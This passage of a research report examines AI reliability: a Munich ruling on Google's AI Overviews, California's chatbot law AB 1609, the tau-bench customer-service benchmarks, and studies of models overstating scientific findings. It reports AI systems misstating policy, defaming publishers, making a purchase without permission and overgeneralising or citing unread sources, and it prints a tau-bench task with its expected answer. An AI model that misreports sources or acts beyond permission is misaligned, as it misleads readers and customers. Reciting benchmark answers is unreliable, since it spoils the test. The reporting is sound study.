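A German court has since rejected an argument much like Air Canada's point about the link. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. A search for one publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced a summary that began with "Yes" and linked two related publishers to subscription traps and to companies with which they had no connection. The first source listed, a law firm's article, didn't mention either publisher.

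Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summary was Google's own content because it had its own wording and structure and made claims found in none of the linked pages. Being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally remove liability for it, and the court added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google told The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), though the court's findings indicate that this one did not.

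The legal basis differs from Moffatt's because the publishers were the subject of the false statements, not customers who had relied on them. Under the German rule, a court can order whoever causes such an infringement to stop, even if they are not at fault, so careful testing would have been no defence. The publishers won an order against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but no compensation. It is an interim order from a court of first instance, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the wider question as an emerging debate.

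California has taken another approach with AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During business hours, they must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person, then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. Penalties reach $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can bring a case.

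AB 1609 does not require a chatbot's answers to be correct, and it would probably have changed little in either of the earlier cases. Cursor had about $100 million in annual revenue at the time of the incident, according to Goldman, far below the threshold. The 15-minute rule also doesn't apply to requests sent by email. Moffatt did speak to an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a customer could claim the discount after travelling. The option to reach a person helps customers who know they have a problem, but those who receive a plausible wrong answer have no reason to use it.

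### Whether liability discourages useful services

Google's lawyers told the LG München I that liability of this kind would make AI in search impossible. The court found that they hadn't explained or substantiated this. It pointed out that people can search without AI summaries, and that Google can compare a summary with the pages it draws on. The judges also considered a lighter rule that would require Google to check a summary only after a complaint, but they didn't need to decide on it because the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't made the comparison.

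Checking does cost money, and some companies may decide that a chatbot isn't worth the risk. An invented example helps to show which ones. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 refund enquiries a year and saves the company $5 on each, or $500,000 in total. Each wrong answer costs a customer $600. If 1% of answers are wrong, customers lose $600,000, which is more than the company saves. If 0.5% are wrong, they lose $300,000. A company that has to pay for these losses will drop or improve a chatbot with the 1% error rate and keep one with the 0.5% rate. Without liability it would keep either, although the less accurate one does more harm than good.

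The example leaves out how customers benefit from quick answers at night, so full liability could discourage companies from running a few chatbots that are worth having. In practice, compensation claims are more likely to deter companies too little than too much. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing C$650.88, and few customers would do the same. If only one in ten claimed, the worse chatbot would cost its owner $60,000 a year and still save it $500,000. Large fines like those threatened in Munich could deter companies more, but they apply only if the company repeats a statement the court has prohibited.

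Some of the discouragement may also be harmless. McMillan advises companies to consider a simple rule-based chatbot as a safer option and to test any AI chatbot carefully before launch. A scripted chatbot can't invent a policy, but someone has to keep the script up to date, and a failure to do so may be what went wrong at Air Canada.

The business lobby opposed AB 1609 mainly over staffing. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) to an early version that allowed only five minutes to reach a person. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) that fixed time limits would push employees to put speed before care and that customers would end up paying. This is a fair concern, since a hurried employee can also misstate a policy.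 Legislators partly addressed it in the final law, which has the longer limit and an exemption for power and network failures, and under which a company shows good faith by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. Companies can also offer appointments, so they don't have to staff their phones for the busiest hour of the year, but a next-day appointment is of little use to someone who, like Moffatt, has to book a flight that night.

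## Customer-service agents tested on the same task many times

The Air Canada and Cursor cases each concern one wrong answer, so they can't show how often a service chatbot goes wrong. A simulated company can give a better idea, because researchers can send an agent the same request many times and check every result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe a widely copied test of this kind, which they built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. (τ is the Greek letter tau, here short for "tool-agent-user".)

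τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, the agent gets a written company policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

### One retail task, step by step

In one of the shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. According to her hidden instructions, if she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe her as sad, in debt and very brief in her replies.

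The agent first has to find her account, for example from her name and postcode, and then look up her order and the prices of the other beds and chairs. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should explain that she can't have both and tell her that the return would refund her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She should then choose the return. Once she confirms, the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her payment method.

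A program then passes the agent only if the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can word its messages in any way and look things up in any order, but it fails if it exchanges the bed before asking about the bottle.

This method is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, but it misses some errors. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass after returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, even though the policy requires it to ask. It could also tell her something false about the shop's other rules and still pass, as long as the amounts and the database were right. The wrong refund advice in the Air Canada case was an error of this kind, since the chatbot changed no records.

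### Counting success on every attempt

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all of k repeated attempts. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits code because a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works. A customer usually gets only one attempt, and a wrong refund may go through before anyone can try again.

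To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the c runs that succeed. Then

pass^k = E[C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

where E is the average over all tasks and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the runs, and 9 of them leave out the failure. The estimate for that task is therefore 9/45, or 20%.

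Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates the chance of k successes in a row, on average. Suppose the true success rate is 90%, so the chance of eight successes in a row is 43%. If testers run the task ten times and raise the observed rate to the eighth power, their estimates average 55% over many such tests. The formula above averages 43%, though its estimate for any single task is rough.

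An average success rate of 90% is compatible with very different values of pass^8:

| How success varies between tasks | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half always succeed; half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Nine in ten always succeed; one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

If all the tasks are equally common, an operator can expect about 100 failures in 1,000 conversations in every row. pass^8 doesn't change that estimate, but it helps the operator decide what to do about the failures. In the first row, they could happen in any conversation, so the operator needs a better agent or a check on every action. In the second, repeated tests would show which half of the tasks sometimes fail, and the operator could send those to employees. In the third, the operator has to take only a tenth of the tasks away from the agent,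 but until then every customer with one of those requests gets a bad result.

Sending difficult tasks to employees works only if the system can identify those tasks early in a conversation. A request to return one item may look simple until the customer mentions that she has already exchanged another item from the same order.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on an average attempt. Its pass^8 for the shop, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

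Yao and colleagues read 40 failed shop conversations. Four of the failures came from mistakes in the customer's instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent gave wrong information or put a wrong detail in a tool call, such as the wrong replacement lamp. In another 25%, it took the wrong kind of action, often because it had misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it left part of the request undone. These categories describe the errors but don't explain why the model made them.

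When the researchers removed the written policy in one experiment, GPT-4o's score fell by 22 points on the airline tasks, to 10.8%, but by only 4.4 points on the shop tasks, to 56.8%. The shop's rules were close to common sense, so the agent could usually do the right thing without them. It might do much worse at a shop with unusual rules. A good score can therefore come from guessing what a typical company would do, though the experiment doesn't prove that the model had learned this shortcut.

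Later versions of the test are harder. In τ²-bench, released in June 2025, the customer can also use tools, for example when a phone company's support desk asks a caller to change a setting. Models score close to 100% on the phone tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 listed at 99.3% on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

The newest version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026), adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. When a customer disputes a payment, the agent may have to look up the policy, block the card, register the dispute and provisionally refund the money, and it fails if it takes these steps in the wrong order. At launch, the best model completed about 25% of the bank tasks. When the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed, it completed only 40%, so trouble finding the rules explained about a fifth of its failures. In most of the others, it had the rules but didn't apply them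 correctly.

Scores on the bank tasks have since doubled. Victor Barres, who helped develop the newer versions, reported a best score of 37.4% in May 2026. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These small differences matter far less to a buyer than the gap between 99.3% on the phone tasks and 51.3% on the bank tasks, which suggests that an agent's performance depends heavily on how long and complicated the company's rules are.

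These are all average scores on single attempts. An agent's pass^8 can't be higher than its average, so the best agent would complete at most about half of the bank tasks eight times in a row. Some testers now look for longer runs of success. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that also grades the records an agent leaves behind and checks whether it succeeds twenty times in a row. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would do that 12% of the time.

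### Easy questions, repeated and reworded

*Humanity's First Exam*, introduced in the first section, applies the same idea to questions that need no tools or company policy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four variants. Kelly and colleagues count a group as passed only if a model answers all four variants correctly on all four attempts, for sixteen correct answers in total.

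The five best models passed 85.8% of the groups on average. The most consistent was GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On single attempts, the five models answered about 97% of questions correctly. If errors at that rate had fallen at random, a model would have passed only 61% of the groups, so the errors must have been concentrated in a small number of groups. The models were able to answer the questions in those groups too, since all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough.

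This is fairly good news for an operator, because errors that recur in the same places are easier to find in testing. But a customer-service conversation can involve a dozen steps, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately tested single questions. Their results are evidence that the strongest models still occasionally make elementary mistakes, but weaker evidence of how often a service agent would make them.

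### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate the two in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of general research tasks. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the tools fail at random. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

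The researchers conclude that reliability improved only slightly over the two years while accuracy rose quickly. This somewhat understates the progress in customer service, since they found moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Newer models also broke fewer rules and estimated their own accuracy better. Consistency improved least, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. One possible reason is that larger models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

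The researchers score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The researchers' measures are only partly independent of accuracy, although they describe them as independent. An agent with an average success rate of 99% can't have an average consistency below 0.96, because it fails too rarely to be erratic. The score adds the most information for agents that succeed moderately often, which includes every agent on the bank tasks.

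Agents with similar average accuracy can differ widely in consistency, as the Princeton team's March 2026 results page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, shows. The page's consistency scores use an earlier formula. They are all multiples of 1/26, and there were 26 tasks, so they apparently give the share of tasks that ended the same way in all five runs. On that reading, the most accurate agent, which averaged 83.1%, had the same result every time on 20 tasks, while another agent that averaged 78.5% did so on only 13.

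These figures imply that the agent averaging 83.1% got between 17 and 20 of the 26 tasks right all five times, while the agent averaging 78.5% did so on between 10 and 13. A manager who compared only the averages would see a gap of less than five points and might choose the cheaper agent, but the gap in tasks completed five times out of five is at least 15 points. With only 26 tasks, neither figure is precise.

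The page also shows why consistency alone is not enough to judge an agent. One agent completed only 32.1% of the tasks on average but got the same result every time on 18 of them, mostly because it kept failing.

Part of the inconsistency comes from the computers that run the models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. Results still varied between runs, partly because tiny rounding differences in the calculations can change a word, which can then change the rest of the conversation. A company therefore can't make an agent consistent just by lowering the temperature.

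Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, to varying degrees. On the airline tasks, one agent kept only 74% of its original accuracy after the rewording, while the most accurate agent kept 93%. These percentages compare averages, so they don't show cases where one task starts to fail and another starts to succeed. *Same Question, Different Answers*, discussed earlier, found that a model's average can hold steady while individual answers change.

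An operator could catch some of the remaining errors by passing a conversation to an employee whenever the agent is unsure, but only if the agent's confidence tends to be lower when it fails. For the most accurate agent on the results page, a randomly chosen successful conversation had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one 68% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, and 68% is still far too low to rely on, although the final paper reports that newer models have generally improved on this measure in the airline tasks.

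The severity of failures also matters. According to a language model that graded the conversations, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model on the airline tasks. Serious violations, such as showing one customer's data to another person, were rare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A bank might reasonably prefer an agent that gets 5% of fees slightly wrong to one whose only error is closing the wrong account once in a thousand conversations.

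### How the tests differ from real service

#### Errors in the answer key

The airline results above cover only 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 had faults. The results page lists answer keys with the wrong passenger details, requests to change flights on dates that had already passed, and keys that required cancellations the policy did not allow. An agent that correctly refused such a cancellation got no credit. A perfect agent would have scored 52% if all 24 faults had counted against it, so the 35.2% that GPT-4o scored in 2024 probably understates how well it did.

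A wrong answer key can also make a good agent seem worse at judging its own accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents seemed much better at this on the 26 sound tasks, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Sierra corrected tasks in the older sets for τ³-bench, using an audit by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and others.

Repeated runs can help find these faults. If several strong agents fail the same task every time, the answer key may well be wrong, and someone should read it before blaming the agents. Yao and colleagues used this method on the shop tasks, running each one more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checking the tasks it almost never completed.

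Test questions can also leak. In December 2025, the Princeton team removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

#### Simulated customers

Simulated customers are useful because they can repeat the same problem hundreds of times, but they are easier to serve than many real people. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome would be correct. Real customers often don't know exactly what they want, and two employees might reasonably offer them different solutions.

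In one respect, the simulated customers may be harder to serve than real ones. One of them accepted the wrong lamp because the agent recommended it, without checking its features, and so the agent failed the task. A careful customer might have noticed the mistake, but many real customers would also have trusted the agent, and a company can't rely on customers' careful reading to get its refunds right.

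Most such tests also leave out anger and distress. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) compares twelve tests of agents, including itself, and only three vary the customer's emotional behaviour. Mei Davis's instructions describe her as sad, but the grading doesn't depend on how the agent responds to her sadness.

Speech adds further errors. When Sierra tested voice agents in early 2026, they completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear sound and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Text models completed about 85% if they had a reasoning mode and about 54% if they didn't. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and couldn't confirm who was calling. Voice agents have improved quickly, but a company can't rely on an agent's score in text chats to predict how it will do on the phone.

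#### Policies that never change

Companies change their rules, but a τ-bench task uses the same policy on every run. An agent could therefore succeed on all eight runs measured by pass^8 and still ignore a new rule. Testers could check for this by changing one rule in the policy, updating the answer key and running the same tasks again. This would be especially useful for the shop tasks, where GPT-4o did almost as well without any policy.

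#### Evidence from live services

None of these scores is an error rate for a service with real customers. Rabanser and colleagues mention several failures outside the laboratory, including a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's permission. These incidents show that such errors happen, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many conversations went well.

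Companies can count complaints, but these miss the errors that customers don't recognise. They can also count escalations, which are conversations that an agent passes to an employee. A low escalation rate may be due to the agent solving more problems or failing to notice the ones it can't solve.

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 conversations. The first escalates 200 and makes 20 mistakes in the remaining 800. The second escalates 50 and makes 80 mistakes in the remaining 950. The second agent looks better by escalation rate, even though it made four times as many mistakes. To detect this difference, the company has to check a random sample of the conversations that the agents finished alone, including those that left the customer satisfied, against the policy and the customer's records.

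Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to an employee who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

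## Research summaries that claim more than the study found

Employees can check a service agent's refunds against company policy, but research summaries are less likely to be checked because most people read them to avoid reading the paper. A summary can mislead these readers even when every number is right, by overgeneralising, which means stating a broader conclusion than the source does. For example, if a trial found that a drug lowered blood sugar in 150 teenagers over six months, a summary saying that the drug lowers blood sugar in teenagers would include teenagers and periods of time that the trial didn't study.

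Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models' summaries go beyond what a study found. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest of which they tested in March 2025. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles.

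### Three signs of a broader claim

Judging whether a study's evidence supports a broad claim takes expert knowledge, so the researchers looked for three features of wording instead.

One way a summary can claim more than the study found is through a generic statement, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it applies to. An abstract in the study reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients without mentioning the doses, the 26 weeks or the result on body mass index.

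Summaries can also overstate a finding by changing the past tense to the present. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense makes a result about the study's participants sound like a fact about coffee drinkers in general.

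The last kind of change is to add a recommendation that the source did not make. One abstract reported "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that these communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". Among the older models, for which the paper gives a breakdown, such changes appeared in at most 10 of 200 summaries. The most common change was a switch to generic statements.

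A text counted as generalised if its conclusions had at least one of the three features. Two researchers classified the texts. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, reclassified 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

### How often models broadened the claims

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a prompt that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

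| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

The paper reports that DeepSeek overgeneralised in up to 67% of cases and LLaMA 3.3 in up to 73%. These are percentages of all 100 abstracts, but 20 of those were already generalised, so a model could broaden only the other 80. DeepSeek broadened 67 of those 80 (84%) and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 (91%). Only 12 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts could be broadened in the same way, because the other 88 already had a generalised conclusion.

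Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation more common in every model that got both prompts except Claude 3.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, though they did not test it, that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Another possibility is that the prompt led to longer summaries, which would be more likely to contain at least one generalised claim.

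The Claude models had the lowest rates of overgeneralisation, and according to the paper none of them differed significantly from the abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 probably did overgeneralise, though less than most of the other new models. It broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed only 2, a split that would arise less than once in 10,000 tries if it were equally likely to err in either direction.

For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries by three of the models with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new studies for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The models' summaries were much more likely than the experts' to contain a generalised conclusion, with an odds ratio of 4.85. These experts are a demanding standard because they write for other experts. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate and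 might have done worse.

### What an odds ratio means

The paper describes the figure of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is a common mistake. The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

After a plain request, 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20% of the medical abstracts, so the summaries were about four and a half times as likely to contain one. They could not have been 39 times as likely, since 39 times 20% is 780%. The paper's figure of 39 is an odds ratio, which is one set of odds divided by another. The odds were 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1, for the summaries and 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, for the abstracts, which gives a ratio of about 32. The paper's figure differs because its statistical model also adjusts for differences in prompts and settings.

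A reader can't tell from an odds ratio alone how much more often something happens. If 10% of the experts' summaries had been generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35% of the models' summaries were, which is three and a half times the experts' rate. If the experts' rate had been 40%, the models' would be 76%, which is less than twice as high.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that generalised conclusions were 76% less likely at a temperature (the randomness setting) of 0 than at 0.7, but this too is a fall in the odds. It would cut a rate of 50% to 19%, but a rate of 89% only to 66%. Lowering the temperature seems worthwhile, but it would still leave a model like LLaMA 3.3 with a high rate of generalised conclusions, and many chatbot websites don't let users change the setting.

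### Whether broader wording is a mistake

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study measures how far a summary departs from an abstract's wording, not whether the evidence supports the broader claim. Science needs some generalisation from samples to be useful, and abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Researchers routinely go further in the discussion section, and readers may want a summary to do some of that interpretation for them.

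Peters and Chin-Yee agree that generic and present-tense claims can be justified, and they did not check whether the ones in their sample were. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the source states, so the summary should be judged against the source. This is fairly persuasive, because a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which conclusions are the researchers' and which the model added.

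Not every change a model makes to a study's claims matters. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower rate of certain cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with a lower rate, and kept both the group of patients and the comparison with people who had no surgery. Hardly anyone would act differently because of that change, but a doctor could well act differently after reading about dulaglutide without the dose. The study counts both as overgeneralisations, so not all of DeepSeek's 87 generalised summaries were dangerous.

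In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and, in 100 separate trials, to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic statement, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The wording had a modest effect on ratings of how widely the finding applied. On a five-point scale, the past tense lowered the average rating by 0.36 and hedging lowered it by 0.30.

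Psychologists reacted more strongly to the past tense than laypeople did. Laypeople still read past-tense conclusions as applying quite broadly, which casts doubt on the earlier paper's suggestion that developers make models report results in the past tense. That would certainly reduce the number of summaries counted as generalised, but it might help a patient reading about a treatment less than keeping the dose and trial length in the summary.

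### Reports that combine many sources

Many people now ask an agent to search the web and write a report from dozens of pages rather than a single abstract. The cited pages can all be real, unlike the invented references in the next section, but some may support only part of the report's conclusion while others limit or contradict it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They tested seven newer systems on 125 research questions from four existing collections.

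Their measure, SmoothScore, uses language models at every step. One model picks out a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges. Two agents then search the full text of each cited document, one for evidence that supports the conclusion and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. Other steps sort the findings by topic, so that two results on cost, for example, end up side by side. Finally, GPT-5 scores each conclusion by the smallest change that would make it match the evidence.

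| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat; the conclusion otherwise stands |
| 3 | Change its scope or certainty; its general direction survives |
| 4 | Narrow it substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace it |

The score doesn't depend on how many findings are on each side. One report predicted that reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good answers, would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents found 61 findings that supported the prediction and 77 that counted against or limited it. The prediction still scored 2, because a method can be mainstream even if it has limits and rivals. A claim that another technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that differ between institutions scored 5, because the sources showed that performance still fell as the differences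 grew.

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement and 4 or more as a severe one. Each range in the table runs from a system's best result on the four collections to its worst.

| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
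| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Most of the overstated conclusions scored 3, meaning they were broadly defensible but lacked an important qualification. Such errors are less alarming than invention but harder for a reader to notice. Some conclusions left out the conditions under which a result held. Others combined separate findings into a claim that no source had tested, such as that three ways to make a model faster would work just as well together.

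### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI makes GPT-5, the judge, as well as Luna and Sol, the two systems with the best scores. To check the judge, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini without knowing which system had written them. One annotator's average scores put the three systems in the same order as GPT-5's, but Luna's lead over DR Tulu was more than four times as large in GPT-5's scores (1.71 against 2.60) as in the annotator's (1.96 against 2.16). Chance could explain much of this difference because there were so few conclusions per system, but it is still a reason to distrust the exact gaps between scores in the table. The check did not include the two Claude systems.

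The same annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had flagged at that level. The other 38% are not all clear mistakes, because the two humans gave identical scores only 58% of the time. Multiplying each share in the table by 0.62 would not correct it, since the annotator may have flagged conclusions that GPT-5 passed. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges, and both gave higher scores than GPT-5. A figure such as "60% overstated" therefore depends a good deal on the judge. Comparisons of one system under different conditions are more reliable, as long as the judge stays the same.

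### Pages cited but not opened

The agents may have overstated findings because they had read very little of what they cited. On 65 questions about AI research, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. For the pages it didn't open, it relied on extracts in the search results, typically about 585 characters long, which seldom have room for a study's limitations.

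Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited, and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.9%. These two figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns text from each page in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much of a page the models had read without opening it.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had Luna and Sonnet 5 write the reports again. In some versions, the model got the full text of every document it had originally cited and could not search the web. In others, the researchers told it to state the conditions of each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger claim, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly justified it. The table shows the share of materially overstated conclusions.

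| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Both changes together cut the share by more than half. This makes sense, since a model can't report a limitation that isn't in the text it was given, and may omit one that is there unless the prompt asks for it. The instructions were also far more specific than "do not introduce any inaccuracies", which may be why they helped where the earlier prompt had backfired. But the two studies also used different models, so they don't show how much the wording of the prompt mattered.

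Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the instructions closely match what the judge looks for. More caution can also make a report less useful. Luna originally advised that software that keeps learning new tasks should protect its earlier knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way, without permanently freezing any of it. This scored 4 because the sources also supported freezing. The new version scored 1 because it listed both approaches as options. It was more accurate but gave less guidance to a reader who had to choose.

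A separate test suggests that revising with the full documents does more than add caveats. When Luna and Sonnet 5 were given the cited documents to revise their first drafts, their scores on expert-written grading criteria rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points, respectively. Without the documents, their scores rose by only 0.4 and 1.1 points. GPT-5 graded this test as well, but the criteria came from outside the project.

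### Why models overstate

#### Not reading the source

Among these studies, only the experiment with full documents directly tested a cause, and it shows that models overstate findings partly because they haven't read the full source. That can't be the only reason, because Sonnet 5 still overstated half of its conclusions when it had the complete text but no special instructions. Most models in the 2025 study also broadened the abstract's claims, even though the whole abstract was in the prompt.

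More recent models have shown similar behaviour with short sources. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise the records of 200 clinical trials using only those records, with the temperature set to 0. On a scale where 3 is fully faithful and 1 is a clear violation, the summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, the lowest score of six categories. Only one person scored the summaries, using a sample of 51 pairs, so the exact figure is not reliable.

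Models may overstate findings less often when they answer narrower questions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 answers each about cancer research papers. However, 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's left out something the human experts had included. The study did not measure overgeneralisation, but claims are often too broad because they leave out a detail.

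#### The style of the training text

Models learn from scientific writing that contains many broad claims, such as the 88 generalised conclusions in 100 multidisciplinary abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralise from such text. This is plausible, but none of these studies changed the training text to test whether the summaries would change.

The effect of temperature is some evidence against the idea that training made broad wording the most probable choice. At a temperature of 0, a model always outputs the word with the highest probability, so a lower temperature should have produced more broad wording if the idea were right. Instead, there was less of it in the 400 summaries that the researchers collected at that setting.

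Models also seem to take most of their words from the source. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) compared one-line summaries by five open models with summaries by researchers. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were absent from the abstract, compared with 46% for the researchers. A summary that reuses the source's words can still overgeneralise, for example by copying most of a sentence but dropping "in adults over 65".

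#### What raters prefer

If the people who rate answers in post-training prefer confident ones, the model may learn to sound confident even when the source is tentative. Developers commonly automate the ratings with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people like.

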